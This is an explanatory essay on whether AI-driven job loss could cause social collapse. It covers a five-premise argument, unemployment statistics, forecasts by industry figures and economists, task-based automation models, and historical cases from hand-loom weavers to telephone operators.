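# Mass unemployment from AI as a route to social collapse: the argument and how economists assess it

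## The argument that AI job loss could break a society

Technological unemployment happens when machines or software take over work faster than the people who did it can find other work. People have feared it since at least the Industrial Revolution, but so far it has not led to lasting, economy-wide joblessness. New machines made some jobs obsolete and hurt the people who held them, but in time new industries grew and hired workers. Some company heads, economists and politicians now warn that artificial intelligence could put so many people out of work, so fast, that an economy or a political order breaks down.

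People are asking the question now because of what AI can do in late 2026. AI agents, systems that carry out long pieces of work on a computer with little supervision, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Dario Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI produces most of the code at the major AI companies. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, reports a March test covering office work more broadly, in which expert judges rated one OpenAI model's answers as good as or better than a human's 83 percent of the time. The test used tasks of a kind that takes a professional seven hours on average.

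### The five premises

The warning is a chain:

1. AI takes over tasks quickly, and in many occupations at once.
2. The economy does not reabsorb the displaced workers in time.
3. Their lost wages reduce spending, loan repayments and tax revenue.
4. Governments do not replace the lost income.
5. Hardship and lost status lead to unrest or political breakdown.

A task is a unit of work, such as reviewing a contract, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Because premise 2 includes the words "in time", someone who expects AI to create plenty of new jobs by 2040 can still accept it, if those jobs arrive years after displaced workers have used up their savings.

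This argument does not require misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, though most arguments about catastrophe from AI depend on it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025) described how Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and others expected the job losses to happen. In their account, the AI companies keep improving their models. The US government says little because it worries about falling behind China or frightening workers, and most people pay no attention. Employers then see the savings and stop opening new positions, then stop refilling old ones, and finally replace their existing staff. Everyone in this account acts on ordinary motives, and the AI does the work its owners give it. A reliable, obedient system would make premise 1 more likely, since unreliability is one of the main obstacles that sceptics expect to slow adoption.

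Premise 3 is unsettled, because some of the people who give the warning do not expect a slump. Amodei described to Axios a possible future in which the economy grows by 10 percent a year, the government balances its budget, and 20 percent of people have no job. In that case, total spending and tax revenue would hold up even as jobless households cut back. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) explains how public finances could still come under strain. Governments tax wages more heavily than capital income, so when income shifts from workers to owners, tax revenue shrinks as a share of the growing economy while the cost of supporting people rises.

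A boom might also strain politics more than a recession. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay of May 2026, argues that voters shut out of a booming economy would be furious, whereas voters in a recession worry about a shrinking one. The essay adds that the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of relief and reform in the 1930s, was possible partly because the financial elite had taken losses along with farmers and the unemployed. If that is right, premise 5 could come true through either a collapse in spending or a boom that leaves many people out, so an economist who rules out the collapse in spending has not ruled out the premise.

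Even so, the argument needs several premises to all be true. If a reader gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that they all hold is about 33 percent. At 50 percent each, it is about 3 percent. The version that goes through a boom skips premise 3, which raises those figures to about 41 and 6 percent. The inputs are made up, but the arithmetic shows how someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

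### Counting people without work

Much of the debate relies on a few official statistics, whose meanings are slightly different from what everyday speech suggests. The labour force consists of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job, and the labour force participation rate is the share of all adults who are in the labour force. A person who has no job and has stopped looking counts as neither employed nor unemployed.

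In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 600 work, 25 are looking for work and 375 do neither. The table shows three different rounds of job loss in the town, each starting from these numbers.

| | Working | Looking | Neither | Participation rate | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 | 25 | 375 | 62.5% | 4.0% |
| 20 lose their jobs; 22 of the jobless stop looking | 580 | 23 | 397 | 60.3% | 3.8% |
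| 100 lose their jobs; all of them look for work | 500 | 125 | 375 | 62.5% | 20.0% |
| 100 lose their jobs; 60 of the jobless stop looking | 500 | 65 | 435 | 56.5% | 11.5% |

In the second row, the town has lost jobs but its unemployment rate has fallen. The last two rows both start from a loss of 100 jobs, but the unemployment rate is 20 percent in one and 11.5 percent in the other. Anyone who watches only the unemployment rate could miss much of AI's effect on work, especially if older workers retire early or young people stay in education because they cannot find a first job.

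Something like the second row happened in the United States in November 2026. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, yet the unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a point because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people. Over the previous year it had shrunk by a million. One analyst called the jobs report "awesomely strong", since an economy near full employment has few idle people left to hire, while another called it "shockingly weak". People leave the labour force for many reasons, so its decline is not in itself evidence that AI pushed them out.

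The November rate of 4.0 percent is low by historical standards. In 1933, at the bottom of the Great Depression, about 25 percent of the US labour force had no work. After the 2008 financial crisis, the annual average peaked at just under 10 percent in 2010. The pandemic drove the monthly rate above 14 percent in April 2020, but it had fallen below 7 percent by the end of that year. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* notes that US unemployment stayed above 10 percent for an extended period only during the Great Depression.

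From here on, "mass unemployment" means an unemployment rate of about 10 percent or more that lasts for years. The definition includes duration because savings and unemployment benefit can support a household through a temporary shock but were never meant to last a decade. Anthropic's framework separates a temporary shock, after which the labour market settles again, from an "enduring restructuring" in which demand for human work stays much lower.

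Social collapse means a breakdown of public order or of the state's ability to govern. Severe hardship or a government's election defeat does not meet that definition. The United States went through 25 percent unemployment without collapsing in this sense, so mass unemployment cannot be enough by itself. Roosevelt nonetheless saw a danger, telling Congress in 1944 that people who are hungry and out of work are "the stuff of which dictatorships are made". A dictatorship that replaced a democracy would count as political breakdown under premise 5, even if it governed effectively.

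Two more measures come up often. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as shareholders and landlords. If the 600 workers in the town earn $36 million out of a total income of $60 million, the labour share is 60 percent. If total income then doubles while wages stay the same, the labour share falls to 30 percent, even though nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut.

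Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or speed up. Tawil cites a well-known study by researchers at OpenAI, the Wharton School and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could speed up more than half of the tasks of over 46 percent of workers once companies had built the right software around it. Figures like this are not forecasts of job losses, though they circulate as if they were. A lawyer who reviews contracts in half the time may take on more clients, spend the saved hours on something else, or lose her job. Exposure doesn't show which of these will happen, so Tawil treats such estimates as an upper bound.

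### Who gives the warning, and how strongly

Amodei's version is the most widely quoted. In the May 2025 interview, he told Axios that within one to five years AI could wipe out every second entry-level job in white-collar work, and that the unemployment rate could reach 10 to 20 percent. He also said that democracy's balance of power "is premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value", and that without that leverage "things become kind of scary". He gave numbers for the first two premises and expressed concern about the fifth, but did not predict a collapse.

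He has restated the forecast several times since, not always in the same terms. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted at length, he wrote that AI would "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. That is a looser claim than wiping them out, since a company can disrupt a job by changing what the person in it does. He also granted that earlier technologies had ended up creating enough work, and said he would "bet pretty strongly against" a repeat. According to the blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he gave four reasons:

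- AI is improving faster than earlier technologies did.
- It covers a wide range of mental work, so a displaced worker has fewer neighbouring fields to move into.
- It advances from less skilled work to more skilled work, and so threatens people by level of ability where older machines threatened them by trade.
- Developers quickly repair its weak spots, which are where people would otherwise have found new roles.

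All four bear on premise 2, the failure to reabsorb workers.

By May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that he invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Similarly, if AI does 90 percent of a job, people move into the remaining 10 percent and get far more done. But Amodei added almost immediately that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies did, and that this could bring "big disruption". Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the change: either Amodei had learned something new, or the bleaker message had begun to hurt his company.

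A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote of a "decent possibility" that AI causes large and enduring job loss whatever anyone does to prevent it, and suggested this may be intrinsic to a technology that broadly replicates human thinking. The framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay plans for unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and a level above any historical peak, without assigning probabilities to them. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Peter McCrory, who holds that post, wrote in July that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year.

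The original forecast's window runs to May 2030, so an unemployment rate of 4.0 percent in November 2026 does not refute it, although the predicted rise has plainly not begun in the headline figure. When Amodei restated "one to five years" in January 2026, the end of the window moved into 2031, and a forecast becomes hard to test if its deadline keeps moving. Critics accuse Amodei of hyping his own product. His company sells AI to employers, so he does have an interest in the matter, but saying that the product will destroy jobs also invites taxes and regulation.

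Tawil's survey of what he calls the "alarmed" camp includes a report from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, which feared that AI could replace nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years. It also includes the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, who called AI-driven mass unemployment "a potential crisis on the horizon". The economist Anton Korinek holds that labour could become optional for the economy if developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all the work people do. Transformer also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Jerome Powell, who was more cautious and said as chair of the Federal Reserve only that this time "may be different". Goldman Sachs, by contrast, expected unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust.

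Tawil summarizes the alarmed position as three claims: AI will become capable of most white-collar tasks, employers will adopt it quickly, and too few new jobs will appear. These claims amount to premises 1 and 2. Even people who hold this position say much less about how mass unemployment would break a society, and many who accept the first two premises have never endorsed the last.

### A sharp crisis, a slow loss, or inequality without joblessness

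People who say that AI job loss could break a society may have different events in mind. In the sharp version, the damage comes within a few years. Amodei's 2025 forecast is of this kind, as is a scenario that alarmed financial markets in February 2026, in which the research firm Citrini imagined the end of most white-collar employment by 2028. The danger in this version comes mainly from speed, because workers have no time to retrain and legislatures have no time to act. Premises 2 and 4 could therefore both hold even in a country with capable institutions and a generous public.

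In the slow version, people lose their place in the economy over decades. Employers hire fewer entrants and let older staff retire, and no single year looks like a crisis. Many of those Tawil calls "patient" expect AI to spread at about this pace, and most of them find this reassuring because earlier generations adapted to change on that timescale. The pessimists reply that more time helps only if people keep the power to use it. Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* describes work as most people's "primary bargaining chip". If the public gradually loses it, governments may have less reason to listen, a process some researchers call gradual disempowerment. Premise 4 would then hold because governments lacked pressure to act, even if they had many years to prepare.

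The remaining version of the argument does not require unusually high unemployment. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, and Akhil Rajan describe how it might happen. Suppose a few AI companies pull ahead and charge high prices, which their customers pay because AI lets them cut office staff. Those workers then compete for jobs as gardeners, waiters and shop assistants, which pushes down wages in those jobs. Later, as they retrain, wages also fall for plumbers and machinists. To the extent that people do find such work, unemployment stays low while pay and labour's share of income fall. The Rajans think current trends point instead towards many similar AI systems at low prices. Profits would then spread through the economy and cheaper goods would make household savings go further, although large numbers of white-collar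 workers might still lose their jobs.

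## How automation removes work and creates it

In the Rajans' scenario, displaced office workers become gardeners and waiters on lower pay, while in Amodei's forecast many find no work at all. Economists judging between such outcomes often start from the same account of how an economy divides work between people and machines. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, and his co-author Pascual Restrepo did much to develop this account, and both optimists and pessimists about AI now use versions of it.

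### Who does which task

The model treats production as a list of tasks. Either labour or capital (here, machines and software) can do each task, and a firm assigns it to whichever costs less per unit of output. Suppose a paralegal earns $40 an hour and reviews two contracts an hour, so each review costs $20. Software that costs $30 an hour to run and reviews one contract an hour costs $30 per review, so the paralegal keeps the task. If an upgrade lets the software review three contracts an hour at the same running cost, each review costs $10 and the firm gives the task to the software.

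Let w be the hourly wage, r the hourly cost of capital, and a_L and a_K the amounts of a task that labour and capital complete in an hour. Capital takes the task when r/a_K is less than w/a_L, or equivalently when a_K/a_L is greater than r/w. Because a_K/a_L varies by task and r/w does not, one can rank all tasks by a_K/a_L and assign those above r/w to capital. Better software and higher wages both shift tasks to capital. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule, except that AI takes over a task one instance at a time, so AI reviews some contracts while people still review others.

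Automation affects workers in two opposing ways. The displacement effect directly reduces the number of tasks people do and their share of the income from production. The productivity effect raises demand for the tasks that people still do, because automation lowers costs. For example, automating contract review makes legal services cheaper, so clients buy more of them or spend the savings on something else.

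A third force, the reinstatement effect, comes from new tasks in which people have the advantage, such as maintaining the machines or selling a service that nobody could offer before. In the model in *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), new tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour, while automation by itself lowers the labour share but can raise or lower the demand for labour.

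### When the same displacement helps or hurts workers

Labour demand here means the total pay employers offer, which equals output multiplied by the labour share. It falls when automation, after counting any new tasks, reduces the labour share by a larger proportion than it raises output.

In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 a year, 60 workers each earn 1, so the labour share is 60 percent. If software took over a tenth of their work and the labour share fell to 54 percent, output would have to rise by about 11 percent, to 111, for total pay to stay at 60.

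| | Before | Very productive software | Barely cheaper software | Barely cheaper software, plus new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 120 | 102 | 102 |
| Labour share | 60% | 54% | 54% | 59% |
| Total pay | 60 | 64.8 | 55.1 | 60.2 |

Displacement is the same in the two middle cases, but workers as a group gain in one and lose in the other because the software saves different amounts. In the last column the software is as mediocre as before, but new tasks restore most of the lost share and total pay recovers.

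Acemoglu and Restrepo call the bad case "so-so automation", in which technology is just good enough for a firm to adopt but not good enough to make the economy much richer. Self-checkout tills and automated telephone menus are the usual examples. A writer for Transformer mentions a relative who lost her job because "AI could do it worse for free". The employer saved her wages, but customers got worse work, so the economy gained less than the employer saved in wages. Workers should therefore prefer excellent AI to mediocre AI if both displace the same number of people, though excellent AI is likely to displace more.

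Automation must cut the cost of a task sharply to raise demand for labour. In the simplest version of the model, each task keeps a constant share of total spending and the stock of capital is fixed. Automating one more task then raises labour demand only if the natural logarithm of labour's cost for the task divided by capital's cost exceeds 1 divided by the labour share. With a labour share of 60 percent, the threshold is 1.67, which means labour must cost about 5.3 times as much as the machine. The machine must therefore cut the cost of the task by about 81 percent. Plenty of technology saves less than that and is still well worth buying.

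This result weakens over time, because high returns on machines encourage people to build more of them. Korinek and colleagues explain that standard models assume investors can always add capital at its usual return in the long run, so all the gains from automation end up in wages. Over a few years, capital grows more slowly, and its owners keep part of the gains. The model does not show how long the long run lasts, which matters a good deal to people who have just lost their jobs.

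A firm can justify replacing workers with machines for a saving of just 1 percent, and tax breaks can make the switch profitable even when it saves nothing. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro Worker* (2026) describes how the US corporate tax code favours investment in machinery over investment in workers' skills. If a machine costs $102 to do what an employee does for $100, a firm that gets a $5 tax advantage will still buy the machine. The economy is then slightly poorer and the employee needs a new job. A government could remove this incentive without slowing useful automation.

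### The lump-of-labour fallacy

What economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy is the assumption that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any work done by a machine leaves less for people. On this reasoning, software that does the work of a million people must leave a million people idle. The productivity and reinstatement effects show why this is wrong, and the historical record also contradicts it. About 59 million Americans had jobs in 1950 and about 160 million did in the early 2020s, after decades of automation and the entry of tens of millions of women into paid work. According to a Goldman Sachs report quoted in Transformer, predictions of a falling need for human labour "have a long history but a poor track record".

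Refuting the fallacy doesn't show that mass unemployment is impossible. People may want an unlimited amount of work done and still prefer to have machines do it. A new task creates a job for a person only if the person can do it more cheaply than a machine. Earlier machines were narrow, so a loom that displaced weavers could not do the clerical jobs that came later, but AI might be able to do new jobs too. Korinek told Transformer that intelligent machines could learn the new jobs and do them more efficiently than people, which would leave displaced workers with "nothing to switch to". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar argument that depends only on speed. He said AI could end up "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs", picking up new skills before people finish retraining.

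The refutation also does not settle what the new work pays, or whether the people who lost the old jobs get it. A former insurance clerk in Ohio gains little from a new robotics firm in Texas that hires engineers. None of Amodei's four reasons for thinking that AI differs from earlier technology assumes a fixed amount of work, so to answer him an economist has to argue about the size and speed of reinstatement as well as cite the fallacy.

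It is still unclear where the new tasks would come from. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu raised this question about generative AI and answered, "I don't think we know those yet". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu's example of the right kind of innovation is the podcast, which greatly expanded the demand for news. Acemoglu contrasts tools that let people offer something new with tools that help them do the same work faster. Uncertainty about the source of new tasks is weak evidence that they won't appear, though, since few people in 1940 could have described the work of a web designer.

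### Lower pay or no job

In the invented economy with barely cheaper software, employers ended up offering a total of 55.1 for the work of 60 people. If wages adjust freely, pay per worker falls from 1 to about 0.92 and all 60 keep working, so the task model alone does not imply unemployment.

Under the cost rule, some tasks return to people when wages fall. The upgraded software reviews a contract for $10. A paralegal who can do the review in half an hour gets the task back if she accepts $18 an hour instead of $40, because her work then costs $9. If wages can keep falling, they eventually reach a level at which employers want everyone who is still willing to work. Displacement in a market with fully flexible wages therefore leads to lower pay rather than joblessness.

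Mass unemployment therefore requires something else that stops wages or workers from adjusting. Suppose pay in the example cannot fall below 1. Employers then cut staff, and at least five of the 60 lose their jobs. The true number would be higher, because output also drops when fewer people work, which reduces what employers can pay. Korinek and colleagues base their forecast of unemployment on two such causes: wages are slow to fall, and displaced workers need time to find jobs in other occupations. A minimum wage can have a similar effect, as can unemployment benefit if the market wage for someone's work drops below it.

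The lowest wage people will accept also affects which statistic reflects job losses. If the paralegal decides that $18 an hour is not worth the commute and stops looking for work, her lost job lowers the participation rate instead of raising the unemployment rate.

Recent versions of the model account for the type of task automated as well as the number. Most jobs mix expert and routine tasks. Korinek and colleagues cite work by David Autor and Neil Thompson in which automating the routine part of an occupation raises the skill and wage of the remaining job, while automating the expert part lowers both. Phone navigation, for example, automated an expert part of taxi driving by replacing drivers' once-scarce knowledge of the streets. Korinek and colleagues also cite a model by Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson in which technology that standardizes tasks reduces wages without reducing employment.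 Both support the view that displacement hurts people mainly through their pay, unless something prevents pay from adjusting.

### What the record shows

Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure displacement and reinstatement in the United States since the Second World War. There is no register of tasks, so they inferred the two effects from changes in each industry's labour share. After removing the part of each change that the relative prices of labour and capital could explain, they treated a remaining fall as a sign of displacement and a remaining rise as a sign of new tasks.

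From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced labour demand by about half a percent a year, and new tasks raised it by about as much. From 1987 to 2017, displacement sped up to about 0.7 percent a year, especially in manufacturing, while the gain from new tasks slowed to about half of that. The shortfall of 0.35 percent a year adds up to about a tenth of labour demand over 30 years. Productivity also grew more slowly than before, so the productivity effect offset less of the shortfall. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment in those decades to these three changes together.

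If a company gains the power to raise prices or moves its labour-intensive work abroad, the labour share of its industry falls, and this method may count that fall as automation. It also understates both effects when an industry automates some tasks and creates others at the same time, because it measures only the net change. The broad comparison between the periods is more reliable than the exact rates.

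The record complicates the argument about social collapse for both sides. Reinstatement does not always keep up with displacement, and over the 30 years to 2017 it ran at about half the rate. Yet US unemployment averaged 4.4 percent in 2017. The long shortfall of new tasks held back pay and employment growth without producing anything close to mass unemployment. Because it developed slowly, it is weaker evidence about a shortfall that arrives in five years.

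Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller measured new work more directly in *New Frontiers* (2024), by tracking the job titles added each decade from 1940 to 2018 to the US Census Bureau's index of titles that people report. About 60 percent of workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940, such as wind turbine technician. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. After 1980 it shifted towards highly paid professional work and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services, so a displaced clerk had fewer new openings at similar pay.

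They also compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations, to separate inventions that automate what workers do from inventions that extend what workers can produce. New job titles appeared more often where the second kind was common, and these inventions raised demand for the occupation. Automating inventions reduced demand and slowed the arrival of new titles. Over the last four decades of the study, the damage from automating inventions grew, while the benefit from the others did not. These findings fit Acemoglu and Restrepo's account and rest on a different kind of evidence. They also suggest that new work depends on what inventors choose to build and does not follow automatically from automation.

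### Acemoglu's estimate for AI

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates the saving from AI, which matters if a technology's effect on workers depends on how much it saves. The estimate uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which making part of an economy cheaper to run raises overall productivity by roughly the size of that part multiplied by the saving. Acemoglu put the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, at no more than 0.66 percent over ten years.

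His estimate is the product of four numbers. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares them with the numbers Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put into the same formula in 2024.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks, by value, that AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
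| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The results differ by a factor of ten, although no input differs by more than a factor of three, because the differences multiply. Economists can therefore agree on the model and still disagree widely about AI. Korinek and colleagues use a similar formula and get a gain of 0.7 percent by 2030 in their modest scenario and 13.4 percent in their extreme one.

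Multiplying the first two of Acemoglu's numbers gives 4.6 percent, which is where his often-quoted claim that AI will profitably automate only about 5 percent of tasks in a decade comes from. He expects AI to raise GDP somewhat more than TFP, by between 1.1 and 1.6 percent over ten years, because better technology also attracts investment.

All the inputs describe early systems. The 20 percent comes from the OpenAI study of what GPT-4 could speed up, and the 23 percent from a study of computer vision. For the 27 percent, Acemoglu averaged two experiments with language models, one on professional writing and one on customer support. He argued that even 0.66 percent was probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check, and AI would save less on hard ones.

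Much of this argument is now out of date because AI has become more capable. Agents now often finish day-long software jobs, which are not easy tasks in Acemoglu's sense. Neither is much of the office work in the March test that Tawil reports. Acemoglu nonetheless kept to a figure of about 0.55 percent in June 2026, when he told Lichtenberg that most research on AI and productivity still concentrates on well-defined tasks with a clear context, and that models cannot judge the mood of a group or connect distant ideas. His objection has some force for work that depends on personal trust or unwritten knowledge, but it no longer justifies a general discount on hard tasks.

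However, better AI changes some inputs more than others. Suppose AI can affect 40 percent of the economy's tasks and saves half the cost of each, both roughly double Acemoglu's figures, while firms still automate only 23 percent of what they could. The formula then gives about 2.5 percent over ten years. If firms automated 60 percent, it would give about 6.4 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on adoption, which has moved more slowly than capability. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper whose analysis mostly dates from June, found that AI use was growing rapidly but most firms used it lightly or not at all. They judged that AI had so far had a small effect on US productivity growth, and thought the recent pickup in productivity probably had older causes.

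The task model suggests that a small productivity gain from AI can be bad for workers, although people often take it as a reassuring sign that AI is not doing much. A saving of 27 percent is far below the 81 percent needed in the simplest version of the model, so by Acemoglu's numbers AI would be a case of so-so automation. If it replaced all the labour in his 4.6 percent of tasks and no new tasks appeared, the labour share would fall from 60 to about 57.5 percent. Even with GDP 1.6 percent higher, total pay would end up almost 3 percent lower. That loss over a decade would hurt workers, but it would be nowhere near enough to cause mass unemployment by itself. The alarming forecasts depend on AI taking over a much larger share of tasks.

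Acemoglu accepts that this could happen with a different technology. He told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", which he doubted was near. By October he was more pessimistic. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti described his interview with the German magazine Der Spiegel in *Nobel laureate predicts destruction of the labour market because of AI* (2026). According to its account, he warned that even coming close to superintelligence would leave work only for manual workers, highly specialized engineers and entrepreneurs, and that the threat could arise within ten years.

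## What earlier waves of automation did to workers

The task model shows how new work can replace old work, but not how long this takes or who gets the new jobs. In most of the past cases of automation that economists have studied, total employment recovered or never fell, yet many displaced workers were worse off for years or decades. This can happen when the new jobs go to the workers' children or to people in another town.

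### The hand-loom weavers

Britain mechanized cotton spinning before weaving. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work; by about 1795 it took 300. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how cheap yarn set off a boom in weaving, which people still did by hand at home. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so many former spinners took it up, and the number of hand-loom weavers grew from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. Many economists of the time concluded that new machinery would always do workers this little harm. David Ricardo, a founder of economics, assured Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce the need for workers.

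Power looms then took over weaving as well. Britain had 2,400 of them in 1813, about 14,000 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. A hand-loom weaver's weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. According to a parliamentary inquiry of 1835, a week's pay bought an average of 281 pounds of basic foods around 1800 but only 103 pounds around 1820. In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind and now believed machinery could hurt workers.

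Most weavers stayed in the trade, and their number kept rising, to about 240,000 in 1820. It stayed near that level into the early 1830s. They competed with the machines by accepting lower pay, as the task model predicts when wages are free to fall. They also had few alternatives. Factory weaving employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, many of them women and children, who cost less. Machines already did most of the spinning, and no other industry in Lancashire was growing fast enough to take the weavers on. Some weavers also refused to give up their independence and work under factory discipline.

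The power loom explains only part of the fall in hand-loom weavers' pay. Their pay had already more than halved by 1820, when there were still about 17 hand-loom weavers for every power loom. The early power looms had also been hardly faster than hand looms. Much of the early fall probably came from overcrowding, since almost anyone could enter the trade. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two improved power looms could do as much as fifteen hand weavers, and there was no longer any hope that their pay would recover.

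Britain as a whole had no mass unemployment in these decades. Farming's share of employment shrank and growing industries took on workers.

### Engels' pause

Economists disagree about how far other workers shared in the gains. Allen (2009) calculated in *Engels' pause* that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while wages adjusted for prices rose by only 12 percent. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described it in 1845. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent to about 50 percent. Wages then grew faster than output for the rest of the century, and by 1900 labour's share had returned to its earlier level.

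Allen's explanation is that the new technology raised the demand for capital faster than the country could supply it. The return on capital rose from about 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners of capital saved part of this income and invested it in more machines, and once the supply of capital had caught up, wages rose in line with productivity. Korinek and colleagues expect the gains from automation to reach wages by a similar route in the long run. On Allen's figures, wages took about 60 years to start rising in line with productivity, which is longer than most working lives.

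Other historians dispute Allen's wage series. Gregory Clark puts the rise in real wages over the same 60 years at 46.5 percent, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put it at 35 percent. If Clark is right, there was no pause. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, mainly because they find his price index more convincing.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, accepts Allen's wage data but rejects his conclusion about the labour share. Newer estimates of GDP reduce the rise in output per worker to 38 percent. Crafts also measures wages by what they cost employers, rather than by what they could buy for workers. The price of cotton cloth fell sharply, so a mill owner had to sell more cloth to pay the same wage, while workers gained little because they spent little of their pay on cloth. By the employers' measure, labour's share rose slightly, from about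 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, and profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners.

Crafts attributes the slow rise in living standards to fast population growth and slow productivity growth, which was below 0.4 percent a year before 1830. That would make the Industrial Revolution a poor guide to a technology that raises productivity quickly. If Allen is right, it is a precedent for workers going two generations without sharing in the gains. Hand-loom weavers' pay collapsed whichever price index is used, so their case is not in dispute.

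Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that Allen also thinks the United States and Britain have been in a new Engels' pause since the early 1970s. If he is right, wages can lag behind output for half a century without mass unemployment, and this pause began long before AI could have caused it.

### From farms to factories

By far the largest case was farming, which employed about 41 percent of the US workforce in 1900, 16 percent in 1945 and 4 percent in 1970. *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box* (Pardey and Alston, 2021) reports that the farm population fell from a peak of 32.5 million in 1916 to about 4.5 million in 2017. Machines also replaced most of the country's 22 million work animals.

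At first, farming's share of employment fell mainly because the rest of the economy was growing. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, the United States had 5.7 million farms in 1900 and 5.9 million in 1945. Over the next 25 years, the number of farms halved and the share of Americans living on them fell from 17 to 5 percent, or from roughly 24 million people to 10 million. This happened during the post-war boom, when factories and service firms were hiring.

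In the 1930s, the same machinery had much worse effects. Boone and Wilse-Samson found that during the Great Depression many people moved back to farms, mostly ones with few machines. Mechanized farms were meanwhile cutting jobs, and many of the workers they let go ended up in subsistence farming or other work that produced little. In better times, these workers would have moved to more productive jobs.

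Tractors had moved many people off the land before the Depression ended. *Have Robots Taken All of Our Jobs Before?* (2019) compares areas whose crops suited tractors with areas whose crops did not. For every ten people living in 1910 on farms with crops suited to tractors, five had left the farm by 1940, and local factories had added two jobs. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the ten included children and others who would not have taken a factory job, but many families must have moved away or found other work.

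### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she connected the lines by hand. AT&T, then the country's largest employer, replaced most of its local operators with mechanical switches and dial telephones, one city at a time. In smaller cities the change usually came all at once.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used this timing as a natural experiment. They studied more than 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched to dial by 1940. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. The sample was limited to white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, who held nearly all operator jobs, and the switch eliminated almost 2 percent of this group's employment. Because turnover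 was high, the switch may have closed off a first job to as many as 10 to 15 percent of them.

Young women who reached working age after the switch were still about as likely to have a job. Among those who worked, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as waitresses rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross interpret as new work. The estimate for total employment is too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs, but the growth in other occupations makes such a fall unlikely.

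The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross linked census records with family trees from a genealogy website to follow them through changes of surname. They compared operators ten years later with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, and with operators in cities that had not switched. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job. Among operators of all ages who still worked, the switch pushed about one in ten into a lower-paying occupation. These averages include many women who would have left work anyway as they got older, so the harm was greater for those who had hoped to make a career of the job.

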